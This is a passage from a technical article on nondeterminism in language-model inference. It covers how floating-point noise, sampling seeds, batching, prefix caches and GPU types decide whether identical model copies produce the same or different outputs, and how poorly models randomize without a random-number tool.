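| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 36.0% | 9.2% | 124 tokens |

The FP32 figures are less certain than the others, because the paper gives 2.2 percent in one place and 5.8 percent in another for the first model. Either way, the extra precision removed most of the divergence. Extra precision also delayed the first difference between the texts, which appeared after an average of 38 to 104 tokens in BF16, depending on the model, and 268 to 463 tokens in FP16.

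In BF16, divergence had much larger effects in the reasoning models than in the chat models, though it did not consistently start earlier. Yuan, Li and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens are often nearly tied in reasoning models, so noise has more chances to change which one is chosen. These models also write far more after the first difference. A different early remark can lead to a different method or another round of checking, so the outputs end up differing in length by thousands of tokens.

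Their scores also varied more. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, accuracy across the twelve settings in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so even the larger figure corresponds to fewer than three problems.

These percentages overstate how often two identical copies would diverge. Yuan, Li and colleagues counted a problem as divergent if any one of twelve texts differed, but two copies produce only two texts to compare. They also varied the type and number of GPUs, which would normally be the same for two requests to one deployment.

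### Training a model to have wider margins

Since a flip depends on both the noise and the margin, a developer can make flips rarer without touching the server's arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* tests this by adding a penalty for narrow margins to the ordinary training loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m_0 - (z_1 - z_2)\bigr).$$

The penalty is zero once the margin reaches the target $m_0$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The study sets $m_0$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured noise because the favourite may fall by the percentile value while the runner-up rises by the same amount. The flip condition contains $2\varepsilon$ for the same reason.

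The main test compared two versions of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, one with the penalty and one without. The penalty reduced flips between running a problem alone and running it in a batch of 32 from 197 to 128, and reduced the share of answers that diverged from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. It also lowered accuracy from 35.94 to 33.06 percent. Shorter answers would have left fewer opportunities for noise to cause a divergence, but they don't explain the improvement, because answers were about equally long in both cases.

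The remaining flips occurred at the same margins as before, with a median of 0.125. The penalty makes narrow margins less common but does not eliminate them, and training does not change the hardware's largest errors. Raising the target soon makes the model's predictions much worse. In an earlier sweep on a model of the same size, doubling the target from 1.5 to 3 increased the loss of predictive quality, measured by perplexity, from 7.5 to 39.5 percent.

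The benefit did not transfer to other kinds of text either. The model trained with the penalty on mathematics diverged slightly more often on programming problems than the one trained without it. All the training experiments used models of about half a billion parameters or fewer, so the method's effect on large models is unclear.

The experiments show that the number of near-ties depends on training. Ordinary fine-tuning without any penalty reduced flips by 22 percent, because it made the model more confident on familiar material. An early version of the penalty instead lowered the median margin from 1.125 to 0.625. It raised the correct token's score relative to its strongest rival, and when the correct token had ranked low, this often left it almost tied with the model's favourite. A system that relied on noise to separate its copies might therefore stop working, or work better, after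 a routine update to the model.

### Different wording and different decisions

In the Feynman experiment, the completions first diverged in how they stated his birthplace, but both versions were correct because Queens is part of New York City. A program comparing the texts would report a difference, even though either version correctly answers the question of where Feynman was born. Likewise, two copies that explain in different words why they will start with task 1 have still chosen the same task.

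Joshi and colleagues distinguish bitwise determinism, where outputs are identical to the last bit, from semantic stability, where the meaning or outcome stays the same although the wording may change. A model can be semantically stable without being bitwise deterministic.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how often repeated runs produce the same text and how often they produce the same answer. They ran five models ten times each at temperature 0 on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On a task about humorous misspellings of band and film names, GPT-4o's ten texts were not all identical for any question, but it chose the same option all ten times on 95.2 percent of questions. On a navigation task, its ten texts were identical for 46 percent of questions and its ten choices were identical for 99.6 percent.

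The choices were much less stable on difficult material. On college mathematics, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, did so for 7 percent. Stability tended to fall as answers got longer. Atil and colleagues could not inspect the commercial servers they used, so they could not establish that rounding caused all of the variation, and their program for extracting the chosen option may have misread some answers. The models are also more than two years old. The results still show that a change in wording sometimes changes the decision, particularly when the model is unsure.

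More recent work on routine material finds that differences in the text rarely change the answer. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), outputs for the same input differed as text about 1 to 7 percent of the time, but a language model acting as judge considered the answers equivalent in over 99 percent of cases. On MATH500, Yuan, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's texts diverged on 99.6 percent of problems, while its accuracy varied by a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. More answers may have changed than that figure suggests, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average and two different wrong answers count the same.

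Noise can change a copy's decision by two routes. It can flip the token that names the task, or it can flip an earlier token and so lead the copy into a different line of reasoning. Let $P_{\text{text}}$ be the probability that the texts diverge before the copies name a task, $r$ the probability that diverged copies then name different tasks, and $q^*$ the flip probability at the naming token when the texts are still identical. The copies take different tasks with probability

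$$P_{\text{task}} = P_{\text{text}}\, r + (1 - P_{\text{text}})\, q^*.$$

If the copies answer with only a task number, $P_{\text{text}}$ is zero and whether they choose different tasks depends only on $q^*$. Suppose a model gives two tasks probabilities of 55 and 45 percent. Sampling at temperature 1 would send two copies to different tasks about half the time. Under greedy decoding, both copies would usually take the same task even though the model is almost undecided, because the margin of 0.20 is more than twice the typical BF16 noise that the fine-tuning study measured in its small Qwen model.

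If the copies reason at length first, $P_{\text{text}}$ may approach 1, and $r$ becomes the limiting factor. $r$ can be small even when the texts have little in common. Many different arguments lead naturally to "Start at the top of the list", so two copies can still reach the same conclusion after noise has led them to argue differently.

A copy also cannot produce the noise on demand, as a program can produce a random bit with a random-number generator. It has no control over how its server groups the additions, and the noise may be absent altogether. The fine-tuning study found that, for one model on one type of GPU, texts of 512 tokens had no noise in their margins at any position in batches of 8, 16 or 32. At 384 tokens, the noise was absent in a batch of 32 but affected about 54 percent of positions in batches of 8 and 16. A copy could write a longer chain of reasoning to give near-ties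 more chances to arise, but it could not tell whether its text had diverged from its twin's without a message from the twin.

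## Sampling seeds and a model's own attempts at randomness

Engineers who want a model's answers to vary sample at a temperature above 0 rather than relying on rounding errors. This deliberately adds randomness after the model has computed its logits. The random numbers come from a generator, a program that turns the sampling seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. Identical copies are more likely to diverge when they receive different random numbers and when the model spreads probability across several tokens.

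### Adding random numbers to the logits

The softmax formula turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$ at temperature $T$. To draw a token, a program can lay these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, pick a random point and take the token whose stretch contains it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this method, inverse transform sampling, the conceptual standard, but it suits GPUs badly because the program has to add up the probabilities in sequence. The Gumbel-max rule gives every token the same chance without those running totals:

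$$x = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + G_i\right), \qquad G_i = -\ln(-\ln U_i),$$

where each $U_i$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The program adds a random term to every scaled logit and takes the token with the largest total. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, most modern serving programs, including vLLM, sample this way.

Liu and Han (2026) explain in *Break Step* why the rule works, starting from the version in vLLM's code. For each candidate token, vLLM draws a random waiting time $q_i$ with a mean of 1, then picks the token with the largest $p_i/q_i$, or equivalently the smallest $q_i/p_i$. The ratios $q_i/p_i$ behave like the arrival times of independent events, where event $i$ happens at rate $p_i$, and the probability that event $i$ arrives first is exactly $p_i$. Taking logarithms turns $p_i/q_i$ into $z_i/T + G_i$ minus a constant that is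 the same for every token, so both versions pick the same token.

The customer-service agent has logits of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. If the four random numbers are 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, the Gumbel terms are −0.19, 1.50, 0.37 and 0.67. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 2.31, 2.85, 1.37 and −0.33, so the agent escalates even though looking up the order has the highest logit. At a temperature of 0.5, the same random numbers give totals of 4.81 and 4.20 for the first two actions, and the agent looks up the order. As the temperature approaches 0, the scaled logits outweigh the random terms and the rule becomes greedy decoding.

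### Two copies with different seeds or the same seed

If two copies have different seeds, their random terms are effectively independent, so the seeds give them private randomness. For the customer-service agent, the collision probability is then 0.47 at temperature 1 and 0.76 at temperature 0.5.

If the copies have the same seed and the same logits, they add the same random terms to the same numbers and choose the same token. Hydari and Iqbal also require that both copies use the same number of draws in the same order. Because a shared seed gives both copies the same randomness, the lockstep argument applies at any temperature.

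If the seeds are equal but rounding has made the logits slightly different, the copies diverge only near a tie, and the tie is between the totals, not the logits. Multiplying every total by $T$ leaves the ranking unchanged, so let $s_i = z_i + T G_i$, and let tokens 1 and 2 have the highest and second-highest totals for one copy. With $e_1$ and $e_2$ again as the rounding differences in the two logits, the condition for a token flip is the earlier one, except that the gap between the totals replaces the margin:

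$$e_2 - e_1 > s_1 - s_2.$$

In the example at temperature 1, the gap between the totals is 0.54, so noise of a few hundredths has no effect.

Near-ties therefore occur in different places than under greedy decoding. If a recipe could continue with "eggs" or "butter" at almost equal probability, noise can easily change the choice under greedy decoding, but two copies that sample with the same seed will usually agree because the random terms separate the two totals. When only two tokens are likely, the probability that these copies disagree equals the change that noise causes in the likelier token's probability. For two evenly matched tokens at temperature 1, the median shift of 0.063 between types of GPU would make copies with the same seed disagree 1.6 percent of the time, compared with half the time for copies with different seeds.

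Karvonen and colleagues measured this agreement to check whether companies that serve open models run them as advertised. They had three models answer 2,000 prompts at temperature 1, then recomputed the choice at every position from the same preceding text and the same seed. More than 98 percent of the tokens matched. They also recorded how far each original token's total fell below the recomputed token's. For Llama-3.1-8B on a different type of GPU, the shortfall was zero to two decimal places for 99 percent of tokens. With the wrong seed, it was at least 2.16 for 10 percent of tokens.

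If two copies have a 98 percent chance of agreeing on each token, they would write the same 128 tokens only about 7.5 percent of the time. Liu and Han found similar rates when they reran prompts in vLLM with the same seed and a limit of 128 tokens. Only 13 percent of the texts from StableLM-2-1.6B and 7 percent from SmolLM2-1.7B were identical. Numerical noise eventually causes copies with the same seed to diverge in wording, but much more slowly than independent draws would.

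### Random state for a slot and for a request

The random state is a random number generator's current position in its sequence. A serving program can keep one generator for the whole batch or one for each request, and this choice determines whether copies draw different numbers.

Liu and Han explain that when requests to vLLM carry no seed, the program samples them in one call that fills a table of random numbers with one row per slot in the batch. Two copies in the same batch occupy different slots and so get different rows, although nobody designed this to separate them. Hugging Face's widely used generation software also keeps the rows of a batch independent.

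This accidental separation can fail between servers. According to a current page of vLLM's documentation, the program sets its overall seed to 0 by default, so repeated runs give consistent results even above temperature 0. According to an older page, the previous version of the engine left the seed unset, and every run differed. If an operator starts two servers with the default seed and sends one copy to each as its first request, the copies could draw the same random numbers. Other users' requests would soon move the two generators to different positions, but a research cluster may have no other users. Liu and Han cite one reinforcement-learning project's report of server replicas sharing a single stream of random numbers.

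In vLLM, a request that carries its own seed gets its own generator, so its draws no longer depend on its slot in the batch. Zhao and colleagues built the same feature into CORUN, their system for reproducible serving. A request keeps its place in the random sequence when it moves to another slot or when other requests finish, and the empty slots that pad the batch don't use up any of its numbers. They tested 32 prompts at temperature 0.6 with a seed of 42, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and each prompt produced the same tokens both times. Two copies of a request sent to such a system with the same seed will also get the same answer.

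Users can make this mistake without noticing because vLLM lets them apply one group of settings to a whole list of prompts. If those settings include a seed, every request starts an identical generator. Liu and Han found the effect even among unrelated prompts. StableLM-2-1.6B wrote "in" at the fourteenth step in 262 of 800 texts, when about 5 would be expected from its use of the word at other steps. The shared random number for that word happened to be unusually favourable at the fourteenth step.

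Whole texts repeat when the prompts are identical. One published research project sent 64 identical empty prompts in each call, with one seed, and asked for 64 samples per prompt. When Liu and Han ran this call pattern with a stand-in model, they got only 64 distinct texts, and each appeared under every prompt. In one round of the project's released data, three quarters of the rows were texts that each occurred between 54 and 60 times.

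Only comparing the copies' texts reveals that they shared random draws, because each text on its own is a correct random sample from the model's probabilities. The devices that generated identical keys for secure login failed in the same way.

Defaults differ between programs. An earlier version of SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, a guide to another open-source serving program, gives 42 as the default sampling seed. Copies that rely on such a default would share their random draws even though nobody chose a seed for them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a separate seed for each request, which lets a user get repeatable text above temperature 0. The current version of SGLang's guide recommends such seeds for training methods that need several different but reproducible answers to one prompt. Copies that have to divide work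 also need outputs that are both different and reproducible.

### Seeds in commercial interfaces

Commercial providers offered seeds to help customers repeat a result, but did not guarantee that it would repeat exactly. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a "best effort" to return the same answer to requests with the same seed and settings. Each response also included a fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters the numerical configuration of its servers. OpenAI expected to make such changes a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched, the outputs would mostly be identical, with a small chance of a difference.

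Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, warned in *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* that some variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint matched. A later page, *Reproducible output*, still labels the feature a preview and notes that answers are generally less repeatable when a request allows longer output, as one would expect from numerical noise.

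OpenAI appears to be dropping the seed setting. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user reports that the older Chat Completions interface marks the seed as deprecated and the newer Responses interface has no such setting. OpenAI recommends Responses for new projects and warns that the parameters a model accepts can vary, particularly for reasoning models.

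If a customer wants copies to differ, it is enough for the provider to make separate random draws for each request, as people usually see when they ask a chatbot the same question twice. The provider doesn't have to promise that equal seeds give equal text. But without a seed setting, the customer cannot choose the draws, record them or check that they were independent.

### Favourite answers

Two copies of a model can sample with independent random numbers and still choose the same answer. If the model puts 97 percent of its probability on one answer, two independent draws will agree at least 94 percent of the time.

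A base model is trained to predict text. Post-training it to follow instructions and behave well tends to concentrate probability on favourite answers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama-3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers per model. All of them chose 7 most often, and one post-trained version, Llama-Instruct, gave it most of the time. The base model's answers were much more even. By a standard statistical measure, the post-trained models were roughly ten times as far from uniform, or more. The larger models were less random on this task than the smaller ones.

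Asking for ten numbers in a row made the totals more even, largely because the post-trained models avoided repeating a number. Their lists most often contained no repeats, while the base model's lists most often contained three, as truly random lists of ten such numbers do.

West and Potts also had the models play hide and seek, which is close to the problem of choosing different tasks. The model picked one of several hiding places, and an opponent who could see its probabilities searched the most likely one. A player who chose each place with equal probability would escape about 86 percent of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 75.5 percent of the time, and Llama-Instruct only 31 percent.

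The opponent's success rate measures the average probability of the place the model is most likely to choose. The probability that two copies choose the same place is at most this value and at least its square. So with independent seeds, two copies of the base model would choose the same place at most about 25 percent of the time in this game, while two copies of Llama-Instruct would still do so at least 48 percent of the time.

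Later work confirms the pattern on more models. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computes each model's whole distribution over numbers instead of estimating it from samples. In all 15 usable pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the tuned version's distribution was less uniform. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports 200 requests in each of several formats. The main model chose 7 in 97 percent of requests for a number from 1 to 10, 42 in 78 percent of requests for a number from 1 to 100, and heads in 85 percent of coin flips. Two copies of that model would therefore get different flips only about a quarter of the time. When told not to choose 42, the model chose 37 in 52 percent of requests.

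### Reasoning without a random-number tool

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that the decisions of six recent models varied less with reasoning, even though a reasoning model makes thousands of random draws before it answers. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In one task, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. Foster used nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent and varied the letters and their order. When the models reasoned first and the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. So a model told to choose a letter a quarter of the time almost never did. Qwen's average error across the nine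 probabilities was 18.4 percentage points with reasoning and 9.1 without it.

Foster also had the models play matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. In the version with symmetrical prizes, the best strategy is to choose each action half the time. In the matching role, the models nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies, Qwen in 1,432, Nemotron in 1,438, and the other three models in 348 to 355 of 360. The models' overall shares were still close to half because Foster had reversed the order in half the prompts.

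Identical copies read the list in the same order, so at those rates two copies of Gemma would never have differed, and two copies of any of the three commercial models would have differed in about 3 to 6 percent of attempts. The replies were sampled at temperature 1 wherever the interface allowed it, so the reasoning almost certainly varied a great deal in wording, but it nearly always led to the same choice. This means that $r$, the probability in the earlier formula that copies choose different tasks once their texts diverge, was close to zero.

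Foster read a sample of the reasoning to find out why. In many replies, the model worked out the correct probabilities and then looked for a reason to choose one action. One reply from Gemma gave flipping a coin as the right strategy, then continued with "But since I have to pick one".

Seeing their own earlier choices did not make the models random either. When Foster gave them a record of their previous decisions and asked for an even split, five of the six switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 percent of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences of ten contained exactly five of each letter. Two copies that start with the same letter and then alternate will choose the same letter every time, even though each copy's choices are evenly split.

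Higher temperatures made the choices somewhat less extreme but did not make any of the three open models match the stated probabilities. Raising the temperature also has only a limited benefit in experiments where copies divide tasks.

### Giving the model a random-number tool

The models did much better when Foster gave them a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. Each model could request up to four numbers and decide how to use them before answering. In the task with stated probabilities, all six models used the tool in nearly every decision. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each letter's stated probability and how often the model chose it. The last column gives the gap expected from perfect random draws in a sample of that size.

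| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.63 | 0.94 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.37 | 1.37 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.74 | 1.04 | 1.3 |

A model that always chose the more likely letter, splitting evenly only when each had a 50 percent chance, would have a gap of 15.4. The models did no better than this without the tool, but with it they were about as accurate as perfect draws.

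The tool helped less when the models had to decide whether to randomize. In matching pennies, Gemma used it in 98 percent of decisions when the prizes were symmetrical, but in only 7 percent when one action carried a larger prize. Haiku used it almost every time. A list of tasks often has an obvious place to start, so copies that are allowed but not told to use a tool may ignore it when they need it most. A prompt can instead tell each copy to draw a number, multiply it by eight, round up and take that task. Foster tested choices between two options, not eight, but this instruction is no more complicated than those the models followed.

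The tool's numbers must also be private. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gemini models ran Python code to draw random numbers, but their answers remained strongly biased. The paper suggests that the tool may have set its own seed. The answers improved when the prompt asked the models to use the current time as the seed, although only Gemini 3 Pro did so consistently. The paper predicts that the bias will return if many copies draw at once. Two copies could easily get the same seed if they read the time in whole seconds, but rarely would if they read it in microseconds.

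### Setting, recording and replaying the draws

An operator can make seeds different on purpose, but has no comparable control over numerical noise. Liu and Han recommend calculating each request's seed from a base number and the request's position in the list. In five base models sampled with one shared seed, 6 to 9 percent of texts opened with the same three words as another text. With a separate seed for each request, the share was at most 0.3 percent. Copies with different seeds no longer have strictly identical settings, but the seed never appears in the prompt, so it gives the model no name or role to reason about.

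A seed is also easy to log because it is a single number. An operator would have to save the batch size, kernels and hardware at every step to record the numerical noise behind an answer, and recreate that batch to reproduce it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) reruns a model with a changed prompt and the random terms recorded from the original text, so a new random draw cannot be the reason for any change in the text. An engineer could use the same method on two copies that collided, changing the prompt or one copy's seed and keeping the other draws the same.

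A recorded seed also lets an outsider check the work. Karvonen and colleagues could tell a wrong seed from the right one with almost no errors after 300 tokens of output, despite numerical noise. Reproducing the output exactly is harder because ordinary servers do not guarantee the same logits each time.

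## When copies share the same noise

Two copies that share a sampling seed add the same random numbers to their logits, so sampling cannot make them diverge. Numerical noise can also fail to make them diverge, because two copies get identical noise whenever the server arranges their calculations in the same way. How often that happens depends on where and when the copies run.

### Two copies in the same batch

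One might expect two requests in different slots of a batch to pick up different rounding errors. With most standard kernels they do not. These kernels are not batch-invariant, but they are position-invariant, a weaker property that Zhao and colleagues define for a batch $X = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ with one row per request. Let $P$ be a permutation, which puts the rows in a different order. The kernel $F_n$ is position-invariant if, for every $P$,

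$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X).$$

Reordering the requests then only reorders the results. The batch size $n$ is the same on both sides of the equation, so a position-invariant kernel may still use one reduction order for four requests and another for five. Every batch-invariant kernel is position-invariant, but not the other way round.

The paper does not report a consequence for identical copies, but one can be inferred from this definition. Suppose two copies occupy slots $i$ and $j$ of one batch and are at the same point in their texts.

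1. The copies have the same tokens and the same stored keys and values, so their rows are equal: $x_i = x_j$.
2. Let $P$ swap slots $i$ and $j$. Swapping two equal rows leaves the batch as it was, so $PX = X$.
3. Therefore $F_n(X) = F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X)$. The results also stay the same when slots $i$ and $j$ swap, which is possible only if $F_n(X)_i = F_n(X)_j$.
4. The results of one kernel are the inputs of the next, so the two rows remain equal through every layer, and the copies' logits are equal in every bit.
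5. Greedy decoding picks the same token for both copies, even in an exact tie, because it breaks ties by a fixed rule. Both copies append that token, their rows are equal again at the next step, and the argument repeats.

The batch size may change between steps as other requests arrive and finish, but it changes for both copies at once. If the noise is large enough to alter the text, it alters both copies' text in the same way. In the earlier example of the row 200, 56, 1, 1, two copies in a batch of four both get 256 instead of 258. Because the copies share all their noise, the lockstep argument applies as if there were none. Above temperature 0, they could still diverge if the sampler drew different random numbers for the two slots.

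The proof requires every kernel in the forward pass to be position-invariant. Zhao and colleagues list the properties of the kernels in their own system:

| Kernel | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | No | Yes |
| RMSNorm (normalization) | No | Yes |
| Softmax | No | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication | No | Yes |
| Ring all-reduce | No | No |
| Fixed-tree all-reduce | Yes | Yes |
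| Attention with Split-KV | No | No |
| Attention without Split-KV | Yes | Yes |

Gond and colleagues reach the same verdict on every kernel that appears in both their list and this one.

The first exception is ring all-reduce, which adds partial sums from several GPUs in an order that depends on a number's place in the shared array. Suppose three GPUs contribute 256, 1 and 1 to a sum and round to BF16 after each addition. For one copy the ring may start with 256, in which case rounding removes each 1 and the total stays at 256, while for the other it may add the two 1s first and reach 258. Two GPUs cannot produce this difference, because they perform a single addition, and $a + b$ equals $b + a$ even in floating point.

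Split-KV attention can be another exception, depending on the implementation. The kernel that Bao and colleagues examined calculates the number of stretches from the batch size and the average text length, so two copies in one batch get the same number. Zhao and colleagues point out that other implementations may vary both the number and the placement of the cuts when the texts in a batch have different lengths. Such a kernel could cut the two copies' texts in different places. According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, Thinking Machines name a further exception, a matrix multiplication method called Stream-K, which uses different reduction orders for different tiles.

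Atomic additions would also defeat the proof, because their order varies by chance. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested models from five families in several number formats and found this randomness only in some models with weights compressed to integers, and only when vLLM used a kernel with atomic additions. With that kernel, Qwen3-8B compressed in the GPTQ format gave different scores from run to run. With another kernel for the same weights, the scores repeated exactly.

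The copies must also enter the batch in step. Suppose a server processes at most 2,000 prompt tokens at a time and receives two copies of a 1,500-token prompt. It can process the first prompt whole but only 500 tokens of the second, which then falls a step behind. Splitting the prompts differently can also change the arithmetic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the complete logits for the same prompts under different chunk sizes, using the default settings of two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. With Llama-3.1-8B, the logits were bitwise equal in 49 of 90 comparisons on vLLM and 50 of 90 on SGLang. With Gemma-3-4B, they were equal in none of 90 on vLLM and 42 of 90 on SGLang.

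### One server at different times

Copies that arrive at different moments never have identical rows in the same batch. They can still share noise if the server processes them in batches of the same shape at the same points in their texts.

Cankaya kept one request fixed and changed the others in its batch. The number of other requests usually affected the result, but their tokens never did. A copy's noise therefore depends mainly on the batch size at each step and, with some attention kernels, on the lengths of the other texts in the batch. Two copies that run with the same batch sizes and text lengths in the same order get the same noise, even if the other requests come from entirely different users.

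*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) tests the effect of shape with speculative decoding, in which a server guesses several tokens using little compute and the model then checks them in one pass. When every pass processed the same number of positions, the model produced the same text with and without guesses for all 100 prompts. For 66 of those prompts, this text differed from what the model wrote when each pass processed a single position. Keeping the shape fixed made the noise identical with and without guesses but did not remove it.

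Different batch sizes sometimes produce the same noise. In Cankaya's tests of decoding, adjacent sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, although this became rarer as texts grew longer. In prefill, identical results became more common with length, and batch size had no effect above about 4,000 tokens. Two copies given the same long prompt may therefore begin their answers in exactly the same state, even if the server processed them in batches of different sizes.

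Padding has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues explain that serving programs record the sequence of GPU operations for a few batch sizes in advance, then fill smaller batches with dummy entries up to the nearest recorded size. A batch of 31 can run as a batch of 32, so identical copies in batches of 31 and 32 may go through the same calculation.

The noise in this arrangement is partly shared. Cooper and colleagues' repeated runs on one GPU give an idea of how much. In ten of their twelve combinations of model and test, between 6 and 25 percent of paired runs produced different texts, and in the other two, none did. Two copies sent seconds apart may share more noise, since the load on a server often changes little in that time.

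### A shared prefix cache

With a prefix cache, a copy's results can depend on whether it arrives first. A later copy reuses the first copy's stored results and computes only what is missing, so its kernels process fewer tokens at once and may add numbers in a different order. Qin and colleagues compared logits computed with and without this reuse on vLLM's default settings and found them bitwise equal in only 3 of 14 cases for each of the two models.

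*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures how often this changes what a model does. The main test used 80 episodes in which a model calls software tools over several turns. An episode takes about ten requests, each repeating the whole conversation so far. The study used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time, so the batch could not vary. It ran every episode twice with the cache off, in ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. All 800 repeats matched the first run token for token.

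On llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, turning the cache on changed what Qwen2.5-7B wrote and did (its trajectory) in 36.2 percent of episodes with 16-bit weights and 75.0 percent with weights compressed to four bits. Those figures come from a single order of episodes. Across ten random orders, the averages were 37.4 and 82.5 percent. The effect also occurred on vLLM, where the cache changed 62.5 percent of trajectories for the same model in BF16.

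Compression made the noise larger without making near-ties much more common. Reading from the cache shifted the margin by a median of 0.16 with four-bit weights, compared with 0.028 with 16-bit weights. Expanding the four-bit weights back to 16 bits and running them through the ordinary 16-bit kernels lowered the share of changed trajectories to 33.4 percent, so most of the increase came from the special arithmetic for compressed weights.

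A single request is much less sensitive to noise than an agent's episode, because an episode has more chances for a token to change, and one changed token can affect every later request. On school mathematics questions with 16-bit weights, the cache changed only 3.5 percent of the texts. Copies that must choose a task in their first reply are closer to this single-request case.

The state of the cache determines these differences, however large they are. In the study's two runs of the four-bit workload with the cache on, 79 of 80 episodes matched. The exception was the first episode, which started with an empty cache in one run and leftover contents in the other. A further test on 100 mathematics questions restored the cache to a known state each time, and every text repeated exactly. In each of three separate sessions, the cached text differed from the uncached text on 2 questions with 16-bit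 weights and 43 with four-bit weights.

For identical copies that arrive one after another on an otherwise idle server, this implies that the first may differ from the rest, which share the same noise and agree with each other. If an operator emptied the cache and repeated the whole job, the first copy would differ in the same way again. That may be enough to make a pair diverge, but in a group of ten, nine still produce the same output.

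The first copy does not differ from the others in this way if an earlier request has already put the whole prompt in the cache. *TraceLab* (2026) suggests that this is common for much of an agent's work. In sessions with two coding agents, Claude and Codex, about 96 percent of prompt tokens came from the cache. The share was 84 percent for requests that followed a user's message and 97.5 percent for those that followed a tool's result. In one example session, the cache no longer held the conversation after the user had been away for ten minutes. A copy that waits that long may diverge from one that does not.

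### Separate servers

Copies on separate machines don't share a batch or a cache, but identical machines still do identical arithmetic. Cankaya got the same bits from different physical cards of the same GPU model, rented from two cloud companies. *Same Request, Different Answer* moved part of its workload to another machine of the same type, and all 80 episodes matched the earlier run, with the cache on and with it off. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable inference, reports a 100 percent match between two machines with H100 GPUs. That system uses deterministic kernels, while the other two tests used ordinary software.

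So the noise on two identical servers differs only if their traffic or its history differs. If a researcher rents two identical machines, starts one copy on each and sends them no other requests, both copies run in a batch of one throughout and share all their noise. Private machines therefore don't make the copies' noise independent, though they look like the surest way to do so.

On two busy public servers, different users determine the batch sizes, so the noise comes closest to being independent. Some dependence probably remains, because demand tends to rise and fall at the same hours on both servers, an operator may balance the load between them, and both may spend much of the day at their maximum batch size. None of these tests ran copies on two busy servers side by side, so they do not show how much dependence remains.

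### Different types of GPU

Copies on different types of GPU can have different noise even if both machines are idle. The outputs of EigenAI's deterministic kernels always matched between two H100 machines but never between an A100 and an H100. In the BF16 tests by Cooper and colleagues, 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and the test, produced different texts on at least two of three GPU types. This is well above the rate for repeated runs on one GPU, although with three GPU types, each problem had three pairs of outputs that could differ.

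This fixed difference is regular enough to identify the machine. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to 30 combinations of GPU type, serving program and attention software. At temperature 0, their classifier needed as few as 113 prompts to identify all three components perfectly from the text of the answers. At temperature 0.9, random sampling obscured the pattern, and accuracy for the GPU type fell to an average of 58 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) had already told GPUs apart with 83.9 to 100 percent accuracy, with full access to the model.

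One question Wimbauer and colleagues used was whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On an A100 with one set of software, Qwen2.5-7B gave "No" a probability of 62 percent. On an H100 with other software, it gave "Yes" 56 percent. These probabilities imply that the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits moved by 0.75, about twelve times the median shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPU types. Under greedy decoding, the first system answers "No" and the second "Yes", and each would give the same answer if asked again.

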